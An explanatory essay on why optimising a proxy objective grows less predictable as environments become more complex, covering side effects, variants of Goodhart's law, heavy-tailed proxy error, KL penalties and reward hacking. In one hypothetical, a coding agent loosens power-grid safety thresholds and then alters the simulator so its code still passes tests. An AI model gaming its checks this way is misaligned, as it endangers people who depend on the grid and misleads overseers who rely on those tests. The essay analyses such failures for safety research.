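# Why the effects of an objective become harder to predict as the environment grows more complex

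## What is claimed, and what the terms mean

A long-standing argument in AI safety is that the effects of giving a machine an objective become harder to predict as its environment grows more complex. A developer writes down a criterion, such as profit or speed, and the system searches for whatever scores highest on it. In a small environment the developer can check every possibility to make sure the best-scoring one is also good, but in a large one there are too many to check, and the system may choose one that damages something the criterion leaves out. The extent to which this argument is true affects how far developers can rely on testing before release and how much freedom they can safely give a system afterwards.

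In a hypothetical case, a parcel company wants software that decides which van carries which parcel, and in what order. Its engineers build a simulated depot with four vans and thirty addresses, and reward the software for the number of parcels delivered per hour. The software tries many schedules and soon groups the parcels by street. This is unobjectionable, and there is hardly any other way to raise the number in the simulation.

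Then the company connects the same software, with the same reward, to its vans in a city. The count can now go up in ways that were not possible in the depot. An office tower takes forty parcels at one stop, so the schedules favour towers and the outlying estates wait until Friday. The routes allow so little time that drivers park in the bus lane and leave boxes in the rain without ringing the bell. Sending an order of six books as six parcels instead of one also adds more to the count.

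The *objective* is the criterion by which the system ranks outcomes or actions, in this case parcels per hour. The *goal* is what the company wants, whether or not anyone has written it down, and it surely includes dry parcels and drivers who stay in the job. Since the objective is a measurable stand-in for the goal, it is also a *proxy*. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) make the same distinction between an "ideal objective" and "explicit incentives" in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*. A *policy* is a rule for what the system does in each situation, such as how it turns the day's parcels and traffic into routes. The *environment* is everything the system's actions can affect, together with the rules by which it changes. It includes bus passengers, although no variable in the software represents them. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly the system selects for high scores.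 Software that compares ten million schedules before choosing one applies more of it than software that compares ten.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, put these terms into symbols. Their environment is a function $\rho(o \mid \pi)$, the probability of outcome $o$ if the system follows policy $\pi$. They write the designer's preferences as a reward function $r^*(o)$ and the proxy as another, $\hat{r}(o)$. A fully capable system picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward,

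$$\sum_o \rho(o \mid \pi)\,\hat{r}(o),$$

and $r^*$ appears nowhere in that sum. For weaker systems they add a number $\lambda$, the optimisation pressure. The system then maximises $\lambda$ times the expected proxy reward, minus a penalty for moving away from a default mix of policies that someone could have chosen knowing nothing about the environment. (The penalty is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another.) With $\lambda$ near zero the system stays close to the default. With $\lambda$ large it goes wherever the proxy reward is highest. Both reward functions rank outcomes only, so this model does not cover an objective that scores the actions themselves, such as imitation of a human dispatcher.

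The worry is older than modern AI. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) described checkers programs that, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat their programmers with tactics nobody had foreseen. He argued that if people start a machine that acts too fast for them to interrupt, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He imagined a bottle factory set to maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold stock before he learns that he should have stopped, and a machine trained on war games that wins on points at the cost of national survival. Much of his case rests on speed, since a human correction may come too late. But he also contrasted ticktacktoe, where a player can survey every possibility, with chess, war and business, for which nobody has a complete theory. The modern argument builds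 on this contrast in complexity.

### The four premises

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. The omission premise: the stated objective omits or mismeasures something that matters.
2. The search premise: optimisation seeks the highest-scoring outcomes wherever they lie, including outside the designer's experience.
3. The multiplication premise: such outcomes multiply with complexity faster than anyone can list or test them.
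4. The no-shortcut premise: no reliable shortcut computes which of them the system will find.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the standard example of omission, in which an objective covers one aspect of a large environment and so gives no weight to the rest. A robot earns reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in its path. If the reward covers only the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for breaking it, but the room also has electrical sockets and walls, and it may not be feasible to identify and penalise every possible disruption.

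Arbital's *Complexity of value* makes a much bigger claim, that no short program could capture the things people value for their own sake. (Arbital is an online reference work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.) The article starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of such things, which includes health, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and a good reputation. A commenter there doubted that this complexity matters much, writing that even if every human wanted nothing but diamonds, nobody would be ready to commit irrevocably to one written definition of that wish. The commenter seems right that the omission premise requires little. It can hold even for a parcel company whose wishes would fit on a page, if the software was never given that page. A reply on Arbital says the difficulty would mostly go away if simple, robust tests could separate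 good outcomes from catastrophic ones, which is a question about the size of the harm more than the richness of human values.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) states the search premise compactly in *Of myths and moonshine*. When a system optimises a function of $n$ variables but the objective depends on only $k$ of them, it will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. In the city example, cutting the slack in a route adds a few parcels, and the objective does not reward slack, so each further cut improves the score until the drivers can go no faster. This happens often rather than always because some variables, such as the colour of the vans, do not affect the parcel count, so the search does not push them in any direction. The variables at risk are those that people care about and that also affect the score. Amodei and colleagues point out that even a tiny advantage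 for the task can be enough to cause a major disruption.

A wider choice makes this worse. Adding options to a set can never lower the best score available, but it can lower the value to the designer of the option that scores best. Arbital's *Context disaster* sets the value of not running the system at zero, and describes a case in which the best-scoring policy from a narrow set has positive value while the best-scoring policy from a wider set, under the same objective, has negative value. Many such cases fall under Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once it becomes a target. Tests in the depot sample the system's behaviour from a different distribution than the one it will face in the city, so the statistical guarantees that come with sampling do not carry over. According to Arbital, samples from one distribution can still be informative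 about a similar one. The dispute is over how similar the two are once the system has more options.

### Counting outcomes, and predicting them without counting

The multiplication premise starts from a count of possible outcomes. If we describe each outcome by $n$ yes/no features, such as whether the driver rang, whether the bus lane was clear, and whether the estate got its parcels by Wednesday, there are $2^n$ combinations, because each new feature doubles the number. Ten features give 1,024 combinations, which an engineer could read through in a day or two. Fifty give about $10^{15}$, which would take a computer more than 35 years to check at a million per second.

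The engineer can't list all $10^{15}$ states, but she may still be able to predict their values. If the features are independent, so that each adds or subtracts a fixed amount of value whatever the others are doing, she needs one measurement for a baseline and one for each of the 50 features. Those 51 measurements determine the value of every state, including those no one will ever see. If features also interact in pairs, she has 1,225 pairs to measure as well, which is tedious but possible. She needs about as many observations as there are states only when large groups of features interact in arbitrary ways. The premise therefore depends on how the features interact, and the number of features alone is little evidence for it.

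Software testers' findings about interaction in real systems challenge the premise. NIST, the US standards institute, accepts that exhaustive testing is nearly always impossible, but reports that one or two parameters caused most failures, with progressively fewer failures from three or more. NIST (2016) added that no failure discovered by its own or other researchers had involved more than six. Testing every combination of six is manageable for a system with fifty yes/no features. The groups of six have about a billion possible settings in total, and a single test run covers nearly 16 million of them.

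This reassurance may not extend to optimising systems. The failures were software faults, and high-order ones were rare because unusual combinations seldom occur. A scheduler under strong optimisation pressure searches for unusual combinations if they score well. Testers can also vary only the parameters they thought to list, which may not have included "one order, six parcels".

Marklund and colleagues give a hypothetical case of the same kind. A utility company uses a coding agent to maintain the software that runs a power grid, and scores the agent on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces the number of outages, and then modifies the simulator so that the code still passes the tests. A designer who has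 identified this failure can typically change the reward to rule it out, but they argue that there are too many possible failures to list and rule out in advance.

The no-shortcut premise is that no reliable method can compute what the system will do with much less work than the search itself. Wiener conceded that people may in principle come to understand any machine they can build, but held that they might do so long after the machine had finished its task. His own example of ticktacktoe is the clear exception, because a player can work out the best move beforehand. Ecoffet and colleagues discuss open-ended systems, which keep producing results that are new to an observer yet learnable. They write that predicting the effects of a small change in the starting conditions may seem intractable, but that there may be higher-level regularities researchers could find and use. The premise would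 then hold for particular outcomes but not for general patterns. For example, a manager may be unable to compute which street will lose its deliveries but still be quite sure that it will be a remote one.

### Unlisted effects and unbounded harm

People draw two conclusions from these premises and use the word "unpredictable" for both. The weak conclusion is that nobody can list the objective's effects in advance, and the strong one is that nobody can put an upper limit on the harm in advance.

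The weak claim does not imply the strong one. The parcel company cannot list everything its scheduler will do over a year, but if the software controls twelve vans with speed limiters and cannot hire people or spend money, the company has a fair idea of how bad the worst day could be. The strong claim follows only if some of the unlisted outcomes are severe, the system can cause them, and they score well enough for the search to select them.

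Marklund and colleagues argue for something close to the strong conclusion. Under conditions that they state formally, a sufficiently capable system that pursues virtually any fixed objective over outcomes will cause a catastrophe, while random or simple behaviour is safe. The danger comes from competence, since in their grid example an agent acting at random would struggle even to get a change to the code accepted. Amodei and colleagues make a weaker claim, that side effects should be negative on average because they disrupt a status quo that people have already arranged partly to their liking. That supports caution, but it does not establish how bad the worst case is.

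### Five senses of "complex"

Amodei and colleagues write that side effects are "much more likely to occur in a complex environment". Five properties can make an environment complex, and they do not all support the same premise.

| Sense of complexity | In the scheduler's city | Premise it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Number of features | Bus lanes, weather, doorsteps, estates | Omission, since there is more to leave out; also multiplication |
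| Number of interacting actions | A late van changes the best route for the others | Multiplication, since the engineer can no longer add up separate effects |
| Sensitivity to small differences | One missed green light puts a van behind a school run | No shortcut, since a forecast needs very exact starting data |
| Responsiveness | Drivers quit, and customers reorder elsewhere | Search, since the system ends up in conditions the designer never observed; also no shortcut |
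| Production of new kinds of outcome | Traders start to sell goods in forms that suit the parcel count | Multiplication, since the list of features is itself incomplete |

More parts do not always mean less predictability. In *Science and Complexity* (Weaver and Wirth), Warren Weaver separated simple problems, which have few variables, from problems of "disorganized complexity", which have so many that probability theory handles them well. He called the hard cases between the two "organized complexity". A city's total parcel volume on a Tuesday is probably a case of disorganized complexity, so a planner can forecast it from averages. Averages are not enough to predict the dealings between a scheduler and two hundred drivers who learn its patterns.

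### What one might predict

An observer can try to predict four things about an optimising system: the score it will reach, the actions it will take, the side effects of those actions, and the value of the whole result to the designer. The observer can be confident about one of these and ignorant about another.

A thermostat is the simplest illustration. Suppose a heater burns a fixed amount of gas every hour. The owner knows next week's gas bill to the penny, while the temperature of the room swings with the weather. Now fit a thermostat and set it to 20 degrees. The owner can forecast the temperature to within a degree or so, and the gas bill swings with the weather instead. Optimisation made the measured quantity more predictable and moved the uncertainty into a quantity that the objective leaves out. (The bill still has a ceiling, because the heater can burn only so much. Here the owner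 cannot list the effects but can bound them.)

Chess shows the same split between score and actions. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out that anyone who could predict the exact moves of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov, could play at least as well by copying them. Its programmers therefore gave up that ability when they built a player better than themselves, but they could still predict that it would tend to win. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* compares Deep Blue with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. In each position, a human opponent assigns a probability to every move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue draws its move at random from those probabilities. Her forecasts for each move are the same for both players, but her forecasts for the outcome of the game are very different. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought unlikely, she concludes that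 the move is stronger than she realized and expects to lose sooner, whereas the same move from RandomBlue makes her expect to win sooner.

Arbital uses the case to reject the idea that people can know nothing about a system more capable than themselves, and for chess that seems right. But outcomes in chess are unusually easy to forecast. Deep Blue optimised for winning, which was also what its programmers wanted, so the score and the value to the designer were nearly the same. The game also has almost no side effects, since nothing beyond the board depends on the moves. The parcel company has neither advantage. Its managers can predict with some confidence that parcels per hour will rise, but to predict whether they will be pleased, they also need to know about the bus lane and the estates, which a forecast of the score does not include.

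## Why a good proxy stops tracking the goal under selection

The parcel company had a sensible reason to count parcels per hour. If its managers graded a few hundred ordinary schedules by hand, they would mostly prefer the ones with higher counts, because a van stuck in the wrong street delivers few parcels and leaves customers unhappy. The proxy therefore rises and falls with the goal across ordinary schedules. But the software picks the schedule with the highest count out of millions, and a relation that holds across the whole set may not hold among the few schedules at the top.

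In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the better-known version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version omits Goodhart's qualifier "tend to", which matters because some proxies keep tracking the goal under any amount of selection.

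### Four mechanisms

Neither sentence explains why the regularity should collapse. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can cause the collapse and often occur together.

The *regressional* mechanism is the simplest. An inexact measure mixes merit with noise, so selecting for high scores selects for both. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidate is probably a better player than most, but not by as much as his height would suggest. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure.

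In the *extremal* mechanism, selection reaches cases where the earlier relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds what it was designed for. An insurer who learned the relation between readings and storm damage in ordinary weather will underestimate the damage from the worst storms. The same thing happens even with accurate readings if someone fits a straight line to a short stretch of a curve and extends it far beyond that stretch.

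Through the *causal* mechanism, a proxy can fail even when the initial assessment was correct. For example, a planner correctly identifies the windiest valley and fills it with windmills, which slow the wind. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a version for language models. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long. A reward model (software that learns to predict how people would rate an answer) may then learn to give longer answers higher scores, and selecting for those scores produces longer answers of the same quality.

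Finally, the *adversarial* mechanism involves someone else with different aims. In a story about colonial India, which Manheim and Garrabrant treat as possibly a legend, the British authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

Of these, only the regressional effect is easy to foresee from ordinary data. A coach with records of past players can see how loosely height tracks skill and discount accordingly, which is what *Embedded Agency* means by "just use Bayes". The same records help little with extremal effects, because the search goes beyond the range they cover. To predict causal effects, the planner needs to know what causes what, or has to build a few windmills and measure again. Adversarial effects can be missing from earlier data altogether, as a survey of snakes taken before the bounty would not have included the cobra farms set up to collect it.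 The experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not capture adversarial effects either, because the models were too weak to manipulate their reward. The paper warns that its measured trends may break down once models can.

### Goal plus discrepancy

To find out how much selection a proxy can bear, we need a model with numbers in it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use a very simple one:

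$$M = G + \xi.$$

Here $M$ is an option's score on the proxy, $G$ is its value by the goal, and $\xi$ is the discrepancy between them. Options come at random from a large set, and optimisation means keeping only the fraction $\alpha$ with the highest $M$, so a smaller $\alpha$ means more optimisation pressure. Most of the paper's results are for the case where $\xi$ is independent of $G$, so that good and bad options are equally prone to error.

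The noise-to-signal ratio, $\varepsilon^2 = \mathrm{Var}(\xi)/\mathrm{Var}(G)$, measures how good the proxy is over the whole set. The correlation between proxy and goal is $\rho = 1/\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}$, so a correlation of 0.99 corresponds to $\varepsilon \approx 0.14$.

Suppose first that both quantities follow normal distributions (bell curves) with mean zero, and that $G$ has variance 1. Take an option that scores exactly $m$. If its goal value is $g$, its discrepancy must be $m-g$, so the probability density of $g$ is proportional to

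$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{g^2}{2}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{(m-g)^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

The exponent is a downward parabola in $g$, so this is another bell curve, and its mean lies where the parabola peaks. Setting the derivative to zero gives $g = (m-g)/\varepsilon^2$, and therefore

$$E[G \mid M=m] = \frac{m}{1+\varepsilon^2}.$$

At a correlation of 0.99, an option that scores 5 has an expected goal value of 4.9. The expected value is always about 2% below the score, so a higher score still means a better option on average, however far the search goes. The regressional effect alone is therefore no reason to stop optimising.

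The correlation between the proxy and the goal does fall among the selected options, because their scores are nearly the same and the small differences that remain are mostly noise. But it falls extremely slowly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that the proxy stays informative as long as the selected fraction $\alpha$ is above roughly $\exp(-1/2\varepsilon^2)$, which at a correlation of 0.99 is the top 2 in 100 billion. Even at that point, the correlation among the selected options is about 0.7.

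The next case changes only the distribution of the discrepancy $\xi$, which is now exponential and exceeds $x$ with probability $e^{-\lambda x}$. Goal values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An option with goal value $g$ reaches a threshold $m$ above 1 if its discrepancy is at least $m-g$, which has probability $e^{-\lambda m}e^{\lambda g}$. Raising the threshold further multiplies every option's chance of reaching it by the same factor, so the mix of good and bad options that reach it stays the same. The average goal value therefore rises at first and then levels off, while the score keeps climbing. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a *weak* Goodhart's law because further optimisation neither helps nor harms the goal.

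With a power law the goal goes back down. The probability that $\xi$ exceeds $x$ is now proportional to $x^{-(\beta-1)}$, which falls much more slowly than an exponential. (This is a heavy tail: extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve.) For a very high threshold, the discrepancy has to supply nearly all of the score whether the option is excellent or worthless, so excellent options have almost no advantage. The mix of survivors drifts back towards that of the unselected set. Among them, the correlation can even turn negative. Given that an option with goal value $g$ has passed the threshold, its expected score is

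$$m + \frac{m-g}{\beta-2},$$

which is lower for better options. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's terms this is a *strong* Goodhart's law, under which further optimisation harms the goal.

The table compares the normal and power-law cases for two proxies that both have a correlation of 0.99 with the goal over the whole set. The values come from the formulas above and, for the power law, from El-Mhamdi and Hoang's formulas with $\beta = 3.5$.

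| Options kept | Expected goal, normal case (standard deviations above average) | Expected goal, power-law case (scale of 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0.50 |
| Top 4% | 2.1 | 0.97 |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 3.3 | 0.83 |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 3.9 | 0.67 |
| Top 1 in a million | 4.9 | 0.53 |

A developer who knows only the correlation cannot tell which column applies to her case. For heavier tails, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb, which is to select no more strictly than the top fraction $\varepsilon$. At a correlation of 0.99, that limit is about the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule gives an order of magnitude at best. Its constants were derived by taking the variance of a uniformly distributed goal to be 1, when it is 1/12. With the correct variance, the peak in the power-law case comes near the top 4%.

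The rule can also be wrong by far more than that. If the goal has a power-law tail too, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. If the goal's tail is heavier, the proxy gets better under selection, and its correlation with the goal among the top options approaches 1. If the discrepancy's tail is heavier, selection eventually does harm, but perhaps very late. In one example with $\varepsilon = 1/256$, El-Mhamdi and Hoang found a strong effect only around the top one in four million options. When they tried a log-normal discrepancy, the goal seemed to rise, fall and then rise again, but they could only compute this numerically and warn that the computation may be unreliable. If it is right, a developer who sees the goal falling cannot be sure that more optimisation would make it worse.

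### When the errors depend on the goal

The independence assumption is probably false, because schedules that neglect customers offer more ways to inflate a parcel count than schedules that serve them well. El-Mhamdi and Hoang used a dependence between the discrepancy and the goal to build their worst case, an *infinite* Goodhart's law. The discrepancy averages zero and has the same variance for every goal value, but its tail is slightly heavier for worse options. As selection tightens, the expected goal value falls without limit.

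Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop independence and study two cases. In the first, the goal and the discrepancy are jointly normal with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$. They show that for large $m$

$$E[G \mid M>m] \approx \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m,$$

provided that the goal varies more than the discrepancy. The goal therefore keeps rising, although the correlation among the top options again sinks to zero. They call this the *benign* form. (The proviso is stricter than it needs to be. The coefficient is positive whenever the proxy correlates positively with the goal in the first place, so under joint normality a proxy that starts out pointing the right way always will.)

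Their second case goes badly. The goal follows an exponential distribution, and the discrepancy has a power-law tail and tends to be large exactly when the goal value is small. Selection for a high score then selects for large discrepancies, and through them for small goal values:

$$E[G \mid M>m] \approx \left(\frac{\eta}{m}\right)^{b-1},$$

where $\eta$ is the smallest possible discrepancy and $b$ now stands for the exponent of its power law. The goal falls to zero, its minimum. More surprisingly, it falls faster when the tail is *lighter*, since a larger $b$ means a lighter tail. Doubling the threshold cuts the expected goal to a quarter if $b=3$ and to a sixteenth if $b=5$. With independent errors a heavier tail was always the worse one, so a developer who has measured the tail and nothing else may not even know in which direction to worry.

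Majka and El-Mhamdi also use "strong" only for cases like this one, where the goal goes to its minimum. In the table's power-law column, the goal only returns to its average, which is weak by their definition and strong by the earlier definition.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a language model to score highly on a reward model. As a standard precaution against a bad proxy, they subtract a KL penalty for moving away from the model they started with. They hope that a policy close to a trusted one can't do anything very strange. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this hope can fail completely when the reward model's error is heavy-tailed. For any reward, however large, and any limit on KL divergence, however small, some policy exceeds that reward while staying within the limit.

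The construction is easy to follow with numbers. Suppose the chance that one of the original model's answers earns a reward above $t$ is $t^{-3}$, and let $t$ be a million. A new policy copies the original except that once in every 100,000 answers it gives one with a reward above a million. Its average reward goes up by about 10 or more. The KL divergence it pays is roughly the frequency of the odd answers times the logarithm of how much more frequent they have become:

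$$10^{-5} \times \ln\frac{10^{-5}}{10^{-18}} \approx 0.0003,$$

where zero would mean no change at all. With a light tail, say one where the chance is $e^{-t}$, such answers are so rare in the original model that the same trick costs about 10. So a KL penalty does restrain reward under light tails, and under heavy tails it can be nearly free to evade. The useful quality of the answers barely moves in either case, as 99,999 out of 100,000 are the same as before.

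When the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of quality, Kwa and colleagues prove that quality rises without limit as the developer relaxes the penalty. Under slightly stronger conditions, they obtain a similar pair of results without KL divergence, for a system that picks at random among all options above a reward threshold.

Existence proofs of this kind don't show what training will do. Kwa and colleagues say that policies other than their bad ones also score highly, and that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They also scored tens of thousands of random and model-written texts with two open reward models, and the rewards were mostly consistent with light tails. Then they searched directly for text that would earn extreme rewards, but the text they found scored too low and was too improbable for such a bad policy to work. These results are reassuring about those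 two models, although the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible texts.

### A flaw in one option per million

The tail results concern limits, and a developer has to decide on the basis of a finite test. Suppose that a rare combination of routes makes the drivers' scanners count some parcels twice, and that one schedule in a million triggers this flaw. The company tests 10,000 schedules at random. The chance that none of them has the flaw is

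$$(1-10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.99.$$

The company would need about three million tests to have a 95% chance of seeing the flaw at least once. When the software searches a billion schedules drawn from the same set, it will come across about a thousand flawed ones, and the chance that it finds none is about $e^{-1000}$.

A search that finds a flawed schedule won't necessarily choose it. If ordinary scores follow a bell curve, the best of a billion ordinary schedules scores about 6 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of the thousand flawed ones would score about 3.2 without the double counting. The search therefore chooses a flawed schedule only if the double counting adds more than about 2.8 standard deviations.

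If the flaw adds 10, the winning schedule scores about 13, but its real value is at most about 3.2, before subtracting any harm from the double counting. A search one hundred-thousandth the size, through only 10,000 schedules, would very probably have missed the flaw and returned a schedule with a much lower score but a higher real value, about 3.8.

The correlation between the proxy and the goal would not have revealed a large but rare error. An error of 10 on one option in a million adds 0.0001 to the variance of the difference between the proxy and the goal, so a correlation of 0.99 over the whole set is still 0.99.

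A random sample of $n$ options reveals flaws down to a frequency of about one in $n$, and a search through $N$ options exploits flaws down to about one in $N$. When $N$ is much greater than $n$, the tests say almost nothing about the options the search will choose from. A bigger environment usually widens the gap between $N$ and $n$. (The calculation assumes a search that samples blindly. A method that climbs towards higher scores may reach a one-in-a-trillion option without comparing trillions, or it may get stuck and never come near the flaw.)

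### Can anyone know the tail beforehand?

One might reply that real errors have limits, and that bounded errors make the law harmless. There is something to this. If the discrepancy never exceeds $B$ in either direction, for any option at all, then the option with the highest score is within $2B$ of the best available:

$$G(\text{chosen}) \ge M(\text{chosen}) - B \ge M(\text{best}) - B \ge G(\text{best}) - 2B.$$

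The argument holds without assuming independence or any particular tail shape. If a thermometer is accurate to half a degree everywhere, a heating system that optimises the thermometer's reading will get within one degree of the best temperature it could reach.

But the guarantee weakens as $B$ grows, and $B$ has to cover the worst error in the set, including errors on options nobody has looked at. Kwa and colleagues note that any error over a finite set of texts has a maximum, so it can't be strictly heavy-tailed. It can still act as if it were, if it follows a heavy-tailed distribution up to very large values. Even a small bound can allow harmful errors, as with the double-counting flaw in the last example, which had a bound of 10.

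Capping the proxy still allows an enormous gap between the proxy and the goal if the goal can fall very far. This gap is largest in the worst outcomes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang raise this possibility but admit that it is speculative. A cap can also introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose returns are naturally heavy-tailed. If its developer clips the reward, the agent has no incentive to account for huge losses.

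Light-tailed error isn't enough to keep quality rising under selection, as Kwa and colleagues show with a counterexample. Quality follows a bell curve, and the error is zero except for options with quality between $-1$ and 1, where it follows a wider bell curve centred on zero. The error is therefore light-tailed and unbiased at every level of quality. Yet very high scores come almost entirely from middling options with large positive errors, so quality levels off, whereas with independent errors it would grow without limit. (They give the limit as 0, but a direct calculation gives 1.) They suspect that a dependence of this general kind explains a puzzle in their results, which is that open reward models look light-tailed, yet other researchers have measured quality falling as models optimise against such rewards.

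So a developer would need to know both the tail of the discrepancy's distribution and how the discrepancy varies with the goal. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers of general-purpose AI cannot know the tail or the point at which optimisation becomes harmful. The discrepancy is the difference between the proxy and the goal, and nobody can write the goal down as a function. They add that the discrepancy can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves unconstrained. They conclude that the strong form of Goodhart's law is a plausible default.

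The first half of this seems nearly right, but it proves less than it might appear to. People can grade an option without having a formula for what they want, so a developer can pay them to grade a sample and measure the discrepancies. But 10,000 grades show the tail only out to about one in 10,000. Beyond that she has to extend a fitted curve, which would miss an extremal change of regime. El-Mhamdi and Hoang leave open how best to infer the tail from a sample, and note that the sample is often biased too.

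The second half of the argument is weaker, because having many unconstrained dimensions does not by itself produce a heavy tail. If the discrepancy is a sum of many small, independent errors, its distribution will tend towards a bell curve, and more dimensions would then make the proxy safer to optimise. The sum has a heavy tail if even one of the errors does, or if the errors amplify one another, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect they do when a system changes the behaviour of the people it serves. Maier and colleagues have shown that a developer often can't rule out the strong form, but not that she should expect it.

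When people know the tail of the error distribution in advance, it is usually because they understand what produces the errors. The thermometer's maker can vouch that it is accurate to within half a degree because she knows what it is made of and over what range it works. To vouch for the parcel count in the same way, the company would have to know the ways the count can be high while customers are dissatisfied, and the number of those ways depends on the city.

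## How much a safe objective must specify as the environment grows

The parcel company could respond to each bad schedule by adding a term to the objective, such as one for dry boxes, clear bus lanes or deliveries to the estates by Wednesday. If a dozen extra terms were enough in a city of any size, complexity would be a minor problem. Several researchers have tried to work out how complete an objective must be before a capable system can safely optimise it, and whether that requirement grows with the environment.

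### What happens to the attributes left out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a designer who cares about $L$ attributes of the world and gives a system a proxy objective that includes only $J$ of them. The designer prefers more of every attribute, but all of them draw on the same limited resources. The system increases the proxy's value step by step for as long as it can.

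Their example is a recommender system, the software that chooses what users see in a feed. The designer cares about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Each is given a number, and the feed's value to the designer is the sum of the four. Because attention is limited, the squares of these numbers can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designer includes only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

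Suppose the feed starts with diversity and well-being at 7 each and revenue and engagement at 1 each, a total of 16. Because of the squares, the higher an attribute already is, the more the others must fall to raise it further. At the start, the system can gain a unit of revenue by giving up about a seventh of a unit of diversity, a trade the designer would gladly approve. The total peaks at 20, when all four attributes stand at 5, but the system continues because the proxy can still go up. Once revenue and engagement reach 7, the total is back at 16, and each further unit of either requires giving up about seven units of diversity or well-being, which the proxy leaves out. The system stops when diversity and well-being reach zero, with a total of 14.1.

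If the process settles, the unmentioned attributes always end at their minimum, because otherwise the system could still move resources from them to an attribute that counts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove why the total can improve early on: if the proxy covers the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they require, and the system wastes nothing, then small increases in the proxy also raise the total. A developer who checks only the early results will therefore conclude that the proxy works.

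In the example the damage is modest because no attribute can go below zero. The paper's main theorem gives conditions under which optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the total below any given level. One condition is that moving the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for instance, if the costs and benefits of the attributes add up and each further increase in an attribute brings less benefit relative to its cost. The theorem also requires that some attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough. Whether one can depends on the environment, and for twelve vans with speed limiters this condition may not hold.

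The theorem requires only one omitted attribute, so it does not show that a bigger environment is worse. To test this, we can extend the recommender example to $L$ equally valuable attributes with the same budget. The best possible total is then $10\sqrt{L}$, and the system ends at $10\sqrt{J}$ if the proxy covers $J$ attributes. With a proxy that covers two attributes, the designer gets 71% of the best total when there are four attributes, 35% when there are sixteen and 14% when there are a hundred. In this model, the percentage depends only on the fraction of attributes covered, so it stays the same if the proxy grows in proportion to the environment.

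The model's assumption that everything competes for the same resources may be too pessimistic. Ringing the doorbell takes a few seconds, so drivers judged by the number of parcels they deliver will stop doing it. Closing the garden gate on the way back takes almost no time, and good habits like this may survive even though no objective mentions them.

### When every comparison has to be right

A proxy can mention every attribute and still give some of them the wrong weight. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a rise in the proxy can never come with a fall in the goal. They call a proxy *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

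$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{goal}}(\pi) < J_{\text{goal}}(\pi'),$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and no amount of optimisation can do harm by the designer's own standard.

In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, although it ignores the kitchen. As a rough rule, an omission is harmless if everything omitted matters no more in total than any single thing included. This requirement is very hard to meet in a city, because the many omitted details would together have to matter no more than the least important term in the objective.

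The omission in the cleaning example is harmless only because the robot has just eight possible plans. Suppose the robot can also choose how often to clean each room. One policy cleans only the attic, every day, so it scores 1 a day on the proxy and is worth 1. Another cleans the kitchen every day and the attic nine days out of ten, so it scores 0.9 and is worth 1.9. The proxy now ranks the first policy higher, even though the second is worth more.

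Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set of policies contains an open set, meaning that the system can shift its behaviour slightly in every direction, then an unhackable proxy must rank all those policies exactly as the goal does, or else one of the two rewards must be the same for all of them. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the system takes each action in each state. Unless the two sets of weights produce the same ranking, some small change in those frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other. Considering only policies that score almost perfectly on the proxy does not help, since that set still allows small changes in every direction.

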